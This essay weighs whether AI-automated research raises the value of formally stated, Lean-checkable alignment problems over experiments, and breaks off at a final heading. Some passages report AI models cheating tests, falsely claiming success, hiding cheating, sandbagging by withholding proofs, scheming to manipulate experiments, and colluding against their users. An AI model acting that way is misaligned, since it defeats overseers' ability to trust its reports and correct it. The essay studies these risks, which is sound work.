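# How AI-automated research changes the value of formally stated alignment problems

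## Formal, empirical and conceptual problems in AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. The hardest case is a future system so capable that people cannot judge its work directly or count on correcting it after a mistake. Researchers particularly worry about scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a goal while hiding it from people.

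AI systems now do part of this research. They prove theorems, write code and run experiments, so a researcher can delegate a task and check the result instead of redoing the work. Delegation is only as reliable as that check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems often oversell their work and stop before finishing, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites figures showing that, on coding tasks with no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

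Alignment problems can be divided into formal, empirical and conceptual ones, which differ greatly in how their answers can be checked. An early division, in adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), separated clarifying ideas from testing them in experiments. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorted research by how people evaluate it, and grouped mathematics with experimental science because both have strong, established methods of evaluation. Separating the two helps when delegating research to AI, because a program can verify every step of a proof but not what an experiment means.

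### One problem of each kind

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pose a formal problem. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, works on the theory of alignment. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function of each number. This one turns *n* input numbers into *n* output numbers. Its matrices, written θ, hold random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*. The task is to estimate

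$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

the network's average output when the input *X* consists of *n* independent standard normal numbers. A method receives the weights and a tolerance ε. Its mean squared error, averaged over random choices of the weights, may not exceed a constant times ε². The method to beat is sampling: draw about 1/ε² random inputs, run the network on each and average the outputs, at a cost that grows as *n*²/ε². Anyone with a rival method can count its operations and compute its error, and opinion does not come into it. The link to alignment is the hope of estimating from the weights how likely a network is to do something disastrous but so rare that sampling would miss it.

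This is a formally stated problem: its terms have definitions exact enough for a proof or a fixed calculation to check any proposed answer.

Whether a training method makes a model less deceptive is an empirical problem. A researcher might train one copy of a model with the method, leave another copy alone, put both in situations where lying earns a better score, and count the lies. Researchers can agree on the count and still disagree about what it means, because a model that lies less and a model that lies only where nobody looks can produce the same number. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model against the bad intentions visible in its written reasoning. The training hid the cheating without removing it. Bowkis and colleagues add a more mundane hazard, that an AI agent could name its test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the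 model being tested. Nobody can safely give a dangerous system a real chance to do serious harm, so all such experiments measure stand-ins for the behaviour that matters. Carlsmith stresses their great advantage, which is that rival interpretations usually imply further predictions that researchers can test at computer speed.

Suppose the training works and someone proposes "never deceives its overseer" as the goal. Deciding whether this is the right goal is a conceptual problem. An AI can mislead by choosing which true things to mention, so the goal must specify whether omissions count as deception. An AI could also be fully honest with its overseer and still refuse to shut down, or deceive everybody except the overseer. Neither a theorem nor a measurement settles what to do about these cases. People have to think and argue about them, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at that, in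 philosophy or in forecasting the far future, much weaker than its record in science. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how its ideas can be checked, not on how deep they are. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because mathematics and observation could test it.

Problems can move from one kind to another. Researchers could once only argue about whether an AI might deceive its trainers, but now they run experiments on the question. A researcher can also turn part of the conceptual problem into a formal one by choosing a definition of deception. In the discussion under the 2021 post, adamShimi warned that when researchers formalize a problem this way, the mathematics tends to look far more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it, even though the intuition is what they care about.

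### Proofs and scores

A proof covers every case that falls under the theorem, even if there are infinitely many, but it doesn't show that the theorem's assumptions hold for the systems people build. A score is the output of a fixed rule, such as the average squared error over a set of test networks. Computing it requires no understanding of why a method works, but the score covers only the cases in the test. A good score may also be unimportant, or may come from exploiting a quirk of the rule.

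Wu and colleagues applied both checks to their own estimation methods. Their theorems concern networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows without limit, and assume that the nonlinear functions are polynomials. Their main experiments used max(*z*, 0), which is not a polynomial, in networks at most 256 numbers wide. The theorems do not give the width at which the methods start to beat sampling, and the experiments give evidence about it only for the networks tested.

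### Lean and other proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 (de Moura, 2025), is both a programming language and a proof checker. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small part of the program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A shared library called Mathlib supplies standard definitions and theorems. Each addition makes the next formalization easier, which *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) illustrates with the prime number theorem.

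A small theorem shows what the kernel does. In words: the sum of two odd numbers is even. In near-formal terms:

> For all integers *m* and *n*, if there are integers *a* and *b* with *m* = 2*a* + 1 and *n* = 2*b* + 1, then there is an integer *c* with *m* + *n* = 2*c*.

The proof uses *c* = *a* + *b* + 1, and the kernel confirms that the two sides are equal. A proof that used *c* = *a* + *b* would fail. The statement no longer contains the word "odd", only its definition. If someone had mistakenly written that definition as "for every integer *a*, *m* = 2*a* + 1", no integer *m* would satisfy it. The theorem would then apply to no numbers, so it would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

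AI systems can run the proof checker themselves and revise until a proof passes. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes this as a strong signal for correctness. Access to the checker also greatly improves performance. Google DeepMind's collection of Lean problems, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), includes a test set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems. Claude Opus 5 proved about 39% of the test set in a single attempt without tools and 68% when it could use Lean as it worked.

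Formal checking can also catch errors that a plausible review misses. In August 2026 a mathematician had GPT-5.6 Sol translate almost all of a paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments, where several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong.

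The checker can itself contain errors. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that would have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar found the other, which could be exploited even under the strictest checking procedure the developers then recommended (Lean, 2026). Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this danger, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. However, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit separate bugs in two kernels at once.

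### Faithful statements

Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement is faithful, that is, that it expresses what the researcher intended.

A small slip in formalizing a false conjecture can make it true. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo *v*, every nonzero remainder modulo *v* occurs as a difference exactly once, as with {1, 2, 4} modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set fits inside a perfect difference set for some *v*. ChatGPT wrote a proof that {1, 2,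 4, 8, 13} does not, and Lean checked it. But a Lean version of the conjecture had accidentally left out the condition *v* > 0, which allowed *v* = 0. Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic, where every finite Sidon set does fit inside a perfect difference set, provided the larger set may be infinite.

Such errors are common even in careful work. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. Some were mistranslations of clear text into Lean, some came from text that left a condition implicit, and others came from text that did not match what its writer intended. An audit of the 100-statement test set found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were harmless variations, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the worrying ones for delegation, because a prover can return a valid proof of less than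 anyone wanted, whereas it would fail on an impossible statement.

AI review does not reliably find errors in formal statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an effort to formalize statistical learning theory, a field related to alignment theory, in Lean. Three false statements survived repeated rounds of review by the AI, which kept restructuring its failed proofs. A human found the fault by constructing counterexamples. The risk of such errors also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) rates it as relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, which involve little beyond whole numbers and elementary operations, compared with statements that rest on long chains of definitions. Formalizing words like "honest" or "agent" would require long chains of mostly new definitions, so the risk is probably relatively high for alignment.

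The best protection against proving the wrong statement is to use one that has long been public. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers. When the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude, checkers could compare its statement with the one already in Mathlib. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the two matched exactly. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few alignment problems have a statement that outsiders have examined for so long.

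### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Solving any of these problems takes many smaller tasks, which vary more than the problems do. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place these tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. Drawing conclusions from a research paper is fuzzy. Recognising a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, strictly speaking, because nobody can write down the criterion, but people judge it easily. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically wrong.

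Theoretical and experimental problems can each be crisp or fuzzy. Some experiments have a clear score, and much theoretical work consists of choosing definitions, for which no score exists.

| | Crisp task | Fuzzy task |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | Prove a theorem from a fixed statement | Choose a definition of "agent" or "deception" |
| **Experiment** | Raise a model's result on a fixed test | Judge whether the test predicts behaviour in real use |

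A task that looks crisp from outside can still depend on judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI searches another model for bad behaviour. Counting the failures is simple, but someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the setting and decide whether an ambiguous response counts as a failure. Those choices affect how useful the count is as evidence.

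### What "value" means

Alignment researchers can decide where to put their time by estimating how much one more hour of human work on a problem would reduce, in expectation, the chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, given the AI help available. For this decision, that estimate is more useful than the problem's beauty or difficulty, which mathematicians may value.

The measure concerns the next hour of work, so it can shift sharply when AI improves. Suppose a useful lemma takes one hour to state and forty hours to prove by hand. If an AI can prove such lemmas overnight, a researcher spends only the hour stating the lemma, plus the time needed to check that the statement captures the intended claim. Stating lemmas then becomes a far more valuable use of an hour, and proving them by hand becomes almost worthless. If the AI would have stated and proved the lemma unprompted, the researcher's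 hour adds little, however important the lemma is. The same applies to an experiment that takes an hour to design and a week to program.

AI help multiplies the value that a problem's answer already has, so it adds little when that value is small. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement, a public definition in Mathlib and eventually a machine-checkable proof, but an hour of work on it would have scored close to zero on this measure, because no known danger from AI depends on where the zeros of the zeta function lie.

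## The arguments for and against shifting effort to formal problems

AI can now do parts of both theory and experiments, so alignment researchers have to ask which of the two gains more. They disagreed about the value of theory well before that. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in an online discussion that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical, measured by either hours or eventual credit. She doubted most of the alignment theory she had seen, except that of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, she disclosed, was her husband. She also thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many experimenters focused on difficulties she considered less central.

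Some readers disagreed strongly. One replied that five years of experiments in the name of alignment had mainly made AI more capable. Another wondered whether theory might matter most while a field is young and experiments might matter most later, as in optics before and after 1800.

Cotra's view was about what the problem requires, so it could stay true no matter how good AI becomes at proving theorems. The newer arguments are based on which kinds of work AI has made easy.

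### The argument for formal problems

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI does best on tasks where people or programs can check the answer.
2. A program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it.
3. Proving used to be the bottleneck in work on formal problems, and AI has widened it.
4. A well-posed formal question is therefore worth more than it used to be.

AI agents still perform best where outputs are easy to verify, such as in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Much of this is due to training, because a company can let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward only the attempts that pass the check. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine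 how soon AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can verify the output, how exact the specification is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Proving a theorem from a fixed statement does well on at least the first three.

An example from Carlsmith shows why trust matters less for some answers than for others. If you ask for the two prime factors of a large number and the factors you receive multiply to that number, it doesn't matter whether a friend or a hostile superintelligence supplied them. Even if a solar cell passes every test you know, however, a capable enough adversary might have designed it to pass those tests and fail later. A machine-checked proof is much closer to the prime factors, provided the proof checker works and the formal statement is faithful to the intended claim.

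Being able to check proofs mechanically is an advantage in alignment, where researchers may have to use AI systems they suspect of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even without scheming, training an AI to win human approval concentrates its remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. A proof checker doesn't overlook errors in a proof that a reviewer might. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate how much checking this saves people: the proof is long and intricate, but they only have to check the statement, which is short. A scheming AI could still find a proof and withhold it, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging, and a proof checker can't detect this.

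Proving has also become cheap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and solved ten on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each cost less than $2,000, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, models already available to the public could also have solved at least one of the ten, a question in algebra about whether "nonsofic" groups exist, if someone had asked them to.

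A case reported in Scientific American shows how quickly a good question can now lead to a result. Members of two teams heard the same open question at the Simons Institute. Later that month, the teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The person who posed the question prompted two papers without proving anything.

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, goes further and argues that theory makes automation itself more reliable. Automated research produces a lot of apparent progress, and someone has to work out which of it is real. Requiring a proof filters out some of the false progress, and testing the theory's predictions filters out more. The founders' slogan is "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", though the ratio is not a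 measured one.

They also want reasons for confidence in a superintelligence before anyone trains it, which experiments on present models cannot easily supply. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. Researchers have proved guarantees of this general type for some reinforcement-learning algorithms, in which a system learns from rewards, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to assume certain things about the training process, prove guarantees from those assumptions, and then make actual training fit the assumptions as closely as possible.

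Even if all of this is right, it only follows that a good formal question is worth more than it was before. A researcher deciding whether to give up experiments for theory needs to know whether the formal question is worth more than a good experiment, which has also become easier to do.

### The argument for experiments

The opposing argument can take the same form:

1. Most alignment work consists of writing code and running experiments.
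2. Experiments give feedback too, so AI can learn to do them well.
3. Experiments concern real models, while a theorem concerns whatever satisfies its assumptions.
4. The hard part of theory is stating the right theorem, and that part stays with people.
5. Automation therefore raises the value of empirical work at least as much as that of formal work.

The claim about where the work lies describes the field fairly well. Resolution's founders complain that safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. But the current division of work doesn't settle where effort should go. If companies neglect theory, that neglect might make an additional hour of it more valuable.

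Experiments provide feedback, and some produce a score that an AI can raise without human judgement along the way. Anthropic had AI agents reduce ten measured alignment failures in this way, and the agents' best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers. Africa adds that running many cheap experiments can partly replace intuition about which one will work. A theorist who simplifies a real problem into a mathematical one has no equally quick way to check whether the simplification kept the features that matter.

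But a score is weaker evidence in alignment than in most engineering. Researchers who want a more capable model can measure capability, change the training and measure again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no such loop, because its experiments can only measure stand-ins for alignment. Physicists once believed in the ether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, but later experiments contradicted the belief before it did any great harm. But a company that wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe could deploy it before an experiment corrects the mistake.

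*Automation collapse* (2024) raises this objection to a plan in which AI systems invent new alignment methods and people judge the methods only by testing the resulting models. Passing the tests is reassuring only if there is a good argument that an unsafe model would have failed them. That argument has to cover the AI doing the research, the environment it works in and the tests. People have to supply it, as they would for a method they designed themselves, unless the AI supplies it and people check it, which may be hard. Automation might still make such a plan much faster, but it doesn't remove the need for the argument. The argument doesn't have to be a theorem, so the objection counts against purely empirical plans more than it supports formal ones.

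The experimental side is right about contact with real models, and Resolution's founders concede this. They expect their theories and proofs to deal with toy versions of the problem, so even after a formal proof, a further experiment could always strengthen confidence.

### The difficulty of stating the question

The disagreement is mostly about whether people can state theorems that matter. Resolution's launch announcement calls choosing good definitions possibly the hardest part of mathematics. According to Anthropic (2026), First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, makes a similar point about research in general, which is that most of it is working out what the question is and comparatively little is solving well-specified problems. If that is true of mathematics as a whole, the difficulty of proving theorems was never the only limit on progress.

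In a 2026 discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant objected that many of alignment's theoretical problems are either too vague to attack or too hard to solve. Theorists have tried for years to prove things about programs that reason about other programs, but programs are so varied that few useful theorems hold for all of them. Other problems lack a definition. A decision theory, for example, might need to handle "counterlogicals", such as what would follow if some false statement of arithmetic were true. No such situation exists, so mathematicians cannot inspect one to see which properties a definition should have, and deciding on those properties is a philosophical task. The participant did not rule out progress, but said someone must find versions of these problems that are solvable and still relevant to AI.

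Africa reports more directly on what takes researchers' time. In March 2026, researchers on three of five agendas in Africa's own group said explicitly that they had not found the right crisp questions. AI was useful for suggesting, say, twenty formalizations, but people had to judge which captured the original worry. Africa guessed that AI would about double the speed of this work, with no dramatic change for 18 months.

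This difficulty also affects experiments, which complicates using it as an argument for them. One example of formalization in the same note is defining "deceptive alignment" (in which a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims) precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Experimenters need that definition as much as theorists do. It is easier to run an experiment without a good definition than to prove a theorem without one, but the problem then arises later, when people have to interpret the result.

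The hard part left to people is mostly conceptual research, which comes first in both kinds of work. The two kinds differ in how much of a typical project this research takes up, but both sides of the debate have little more than impressions of that share.

Africa also tentatively estimated that well-specified theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months after machine-learning experiments. OpenAI's ten proofs came less than five months after that estimate. They make it doubtful that proving is still slower to automate than running experiments, at least once somebody has stated the problem. They don't show how long it takes to state a problem.

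### Carlsmith's order of work

Carlsmith's 2025 essay groups formal and empirical work together, so it does not fit either argument exactly. It recommends automating whatever people can check, by experiment or by formal methods, and then using the results to help automate conceptual research. Carlsmith expects this plan to rely mostly on experiments, treats formal methods as less central, and does not recommend a specific split of effort between empirical and conceptual research.

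The second step assumes that methods for checking research can themselves be tested experimentally. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people find them. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones with known answers, to estimate how far to trust it on problems that nobody can check. A large supply of automated experimenters would make these experiments much faster. If the methods worked, people could use them on conceptual questions, such as whether a proposed definition of honesty is the right one.

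Carlsmith classes formalization as conceptual work, because no formal method can test whether a definition is faithful to the idea behind it. Much of what formal alignment work has contributed so far is such definitions, which limits how much of it the first step can automate. Like purely empirical plans, the plan is also vulnerable to a scheming model, which could manipulate the experiments meant to show whether people can trust it. Carlsmith therefore makes detecting and preventing scheming one of the top priorities for automated experimenters, and considers checkable work the safest to request from a model that might be scheming.

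### How much a speed-up is worth

A simple formula helps to compare the two arguments. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work on a project and does that share *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. It is the sum of the part that people still do and the shortened part that AI does. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

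| Invented case | AI's share of the work (*p*) | Speed-up on that share (*s*) | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, if stating the problem is fairly easy | 0.6 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Experiments | 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Theory, if stating the problem is hard | 0.3 | 20 | 1.4 |

In the first case, AI proves theorems twenty times as fast as people, but the project overall speeds up no more than the experimental work does, where AI is only five times as fast. This is because the 40% of the work that people still do takes up almost all the remaining time. If finding the right statement takes up more of the project, as in the last row, most of the advantage disappears.

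Better provers barely change this. With an infinitely fast prover, the first case would rise from 2.3 to 2.5 and the last would stay at about 1.4. Experiments would gain more from faster automation, since raising their *s* from 5 to 20 would lift them from 2.3 to 3.0. Speeding up the human part would help more in both cases. If AI also doubled the speed at which people state problems, which is roughly Africa's guess, the first case would rise from 2.3 to 4.3. The same doubling for the human part of experiments would bring them to 3.4. On these figures, an AI that is mildly useful for choosing definitions would help a theorist more than one that proves theorems a hundred times as fast as today's.

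Values of *p* and *s* are hard to find, although OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how AI speeds up some of their own research. The human share has to include checking that a formal statement is faithful or, for an experiment, interpreting the result. Experiments may also have to wait for computing power. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than research on making AI more capable, but that this could change if scheming originated in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and researchers had to repeat that stage many times.

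The formula also leaves out relevance, meaning how much the answers would help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that before automation an hour of experiments reduced the risk of catastrophe four times as much as an hour of theory. If AI speeds up both by 2.3, experiments are still four times as valuable. To match them, theory would need a speed-up of about 9, which with *s* at 20 would require AI to take over some 94% of the theoretical work. Someone who shares Cotra's view of what the problem requires can therefore accept every claim about AI's talent for proofs and still choose experiments. Someone who thinks that only theory can give confidence in a superintelligence before its training will start from a ratio that favours theory.

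*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, includes a problem that shows how hard it is to judge relevance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In this problem, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

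Martin Löb's theorem removes the deadlock. It states that if a formal system such as standard arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then it also proves φ. Here, φ is "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both programs cooperate. A program that has to finish can only search proofs up to some length *k*, and one of Levine's open problems is to find an explicit length above which two such programs are sure to cooperate.

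This problem is attractive to delegate because its terms are exact once someone fixes the proof system, and Levine reports that an automated pipeline has already written cooperation proofs for pairs of programs in Lean. Its value for safety depends on whether real AI agents will ever be transparent to each other in this way. Today's agents run on neural networks with billions of weights, and nobody can prove anything comparable about their behaviour. Levine presents the theorem as a proof of concept and adds that agents which can read each other might also collude against the people they work for. Finding a precise value for *k* would not settle whether real agents will become transparent to each other or whether they would then collude.

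### Whether to prove now or later

If proving keeps getting easier, researchers could write problems down now and leave the proofs to later AI. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged theorists in 2024 to prepare banks of questions for this purpose. OpenAI's ten problems illustrate the appeal, since people had stated them at least a decade before AI could use them, and the statements were still good. Carlsmith warns more generally that people can waste time on work they could have done far more efficiently after the next advance in AI capability.

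Proofs are also unusually safe to postpone, because a proof checker can verify an AI's proofs even if the AI of 2028 turns out to be untrustworthy. An untrustworthy AI's advice on which definition of honesty to adopt would be close to useless, which is a reason for people to work on definitions first.

Building a bank of questions without trying to prove them is risky, because stating a problem well depends partly on attempting the proof. A failed proof may reveal that the statement is false, and a suspiciously short one may reveal that a definition applies to nothing. Researchers who write a hundred statements and try to prove none of them will probably end up with many bad ones. Cheap AI provers already help, because a researcher can run one on a draft statement overnight and learn something about the statement even if it finds no proof.

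Long lists of questions are also no longer scarce. While Levine was writing the survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, and Levine has since made these problems public. Somebody still has to decide which of them are worth solving.

The other objection to waiting is that time may be short. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and before then a theorem has to lead to a method, the method has to pass experiments, and a company has to adopt it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) repeats their view that the time to automate alignment research is now. They also warn that AI companies may not share their strongest models with outside groups, so a theorist who waits for a better prover may not get to use it.

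Some who joined them are less hopeful. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) introduces theorists who study what agents and goals are. It says their work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race towards superintelligence is a higher priority. The theorists plan to try using AI to speed up their research, but they don't know how much it will help.

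A sensible rule is to prove a result now if it affects the next decision. If a theorem would determine whether researchers should abandon a training method or spend another year on it, waiting until the proof takes less effort would waste more work than it saves. Statements that no decision depends on yet can be written down and left for later, preferably after a few automated attempts to refute them.

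### What would favour each side

If AI resolved another famous conjecture, that would be little evidence for either side of this dispute. Both sides can already accept that AI proves hard theorems, and people would have examined the conjecture's statement for decades. A higher score on an existing safety test would also be weak evidence, since everyone agrees that AI can raise scores.

The case for formal problems would be much stronger with one clear example in which a person stated an alignment problem, AI proved the theorem, and the result changed how a company trains or tests a model. It would also be stronger if theorems about simplified networks kept predicting the behavior of networks in actual use, or if records of theorists' time showed that they seldom had to rewrite their definitions.

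The case for experiments would be stronger if AI proved many theorems about alignment and experimenters used none of them, or if theorists with the best provers still spent most of their time looking for the right statement to prove. The most persuasive evidence from empirical work would be AI-discovered training methods that keep working on larger models and in situations their developers never tested, including ones where a model could gain by misbehaving and sees no sign that anyone is watching.

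Both arguments assume that people will keep supplying the questions, but AI might also become good at choosing definitions and designing tests. That would weaken the assumption, and an hour of human work on either kind of problem might then add very little.

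## A 2024 forecast about AI mathematics, checked against the proofs of 2026

The advice to prepare questions for later AI is about two years old, so it can now be checked against events. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* went online in late December 2024, days after OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics questions. Its author, an undergraduate, expected formal mathematics to improve faster than other AI abilities because programs can check proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already used proofs in Lean to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

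The author expected that within months companies would release models that wrote near-superhuman Lean proofs. For a period, these models would solve problems on demand but remain bad at carrying out long plans, so the scarce skill would be posing questions. The author thought theorists had two or three months to agree on formal definitions in every field that alignment theory touches and to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each. The author also recommended insisting on machine-checked proofs, since most models of the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish. One reader endorsed the general direction but thought the period could last several years.

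The forecast's timing was off by more than a year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, but it wrote in ordinary language. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of Paul Erdős's open problems and another system translated the proofs into Lean, though mathematicians generally considered those problems relatively easy. Lean proofs of major open problems arrived on 1 August 2026, 19 months after the forecast, with OpenAI's ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

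### The definitions missing from Lean

The first problem was with the question bank. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the forecaster reported that Lean users had not formalized most of the objects that alignment questions mention, such as probabilistic networks (random quantities that influence one another), computational complexity (how much time or memory a problem takes to solve) and Nash equilibria (choices of strategy from which no player gains by switching alone). There was no question bank because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". The forecaster began writing the definitions, but the project soon became too large for one student.

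Some of these definitions now exist in Lean, but they are scattered. Complexity theory is the most useful of the three for alignment, because theorists also use it to state what debate between AI systems can guarantee. OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 come with Lean definitions of randomized computation and of a well-known family of hard problems. Other parts of the subject still lack such definitions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) belongs to proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be. Its author knew of no established Lean library for proof complexity or arithmetic circuits, so Claude Fable 5.1 had to include its own definitions when it wrote the formalization. The author inspected them but warned that they might still contain errors.

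For game theory, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes in Lean the theory of programs that read each other's code, the setting of the FairBot example. It needs no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. It also tracks the length of proofs, which an earlier Lean project on such programs did not do. It covers a specialized area of game theory and is not a general library for Nash equilibria. None of these projects is about probabilistic networks.

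Missing definitions also weaken the proofs people obtain. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved shapes. Mathlib lacked many of the subject's basic objects, including mean-curvature flow, in which a surface moves at a speed set by its curvature. For some of the harder proofs, the researchers therefore entered geometric facts as named assumptions. Lean then certified that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, and people had to judge whether the assumptions were true and expressed the intended facts. Formal proofs about training an AI would probably need many more such assumptions.

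### A counterexample that took a day to verify

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited Claude Fable 5 with helping to find it. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. For this map it is

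$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1,$$

which is the same everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse.

Alpöge's example is a polynomial map of degree 7 that takes three complex numbers to three complex numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is constant, but two different inputs give the same output, so it has no inverse. Checking this requires only differentiating polynomials, computing a three-by-three determinant and evaluating the map at two points. Fortune (2026) reported that the result had already been verified when the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Within a day, it had also been formally verified in Isabelle, another proof checker.

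Finding the example was much harder. A map of this kind can have up to 360 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10<sup>171</sup> maps to try. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example. The two-variable case, which Liu says experts mostly care about, is still open.

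Alignment theorists could use AI in the same way on their own proposals. Many of these have the form "every system with property A also has property B", and one explicit system with A but not B would refute such a claim.

### Unique Games and L = BPL

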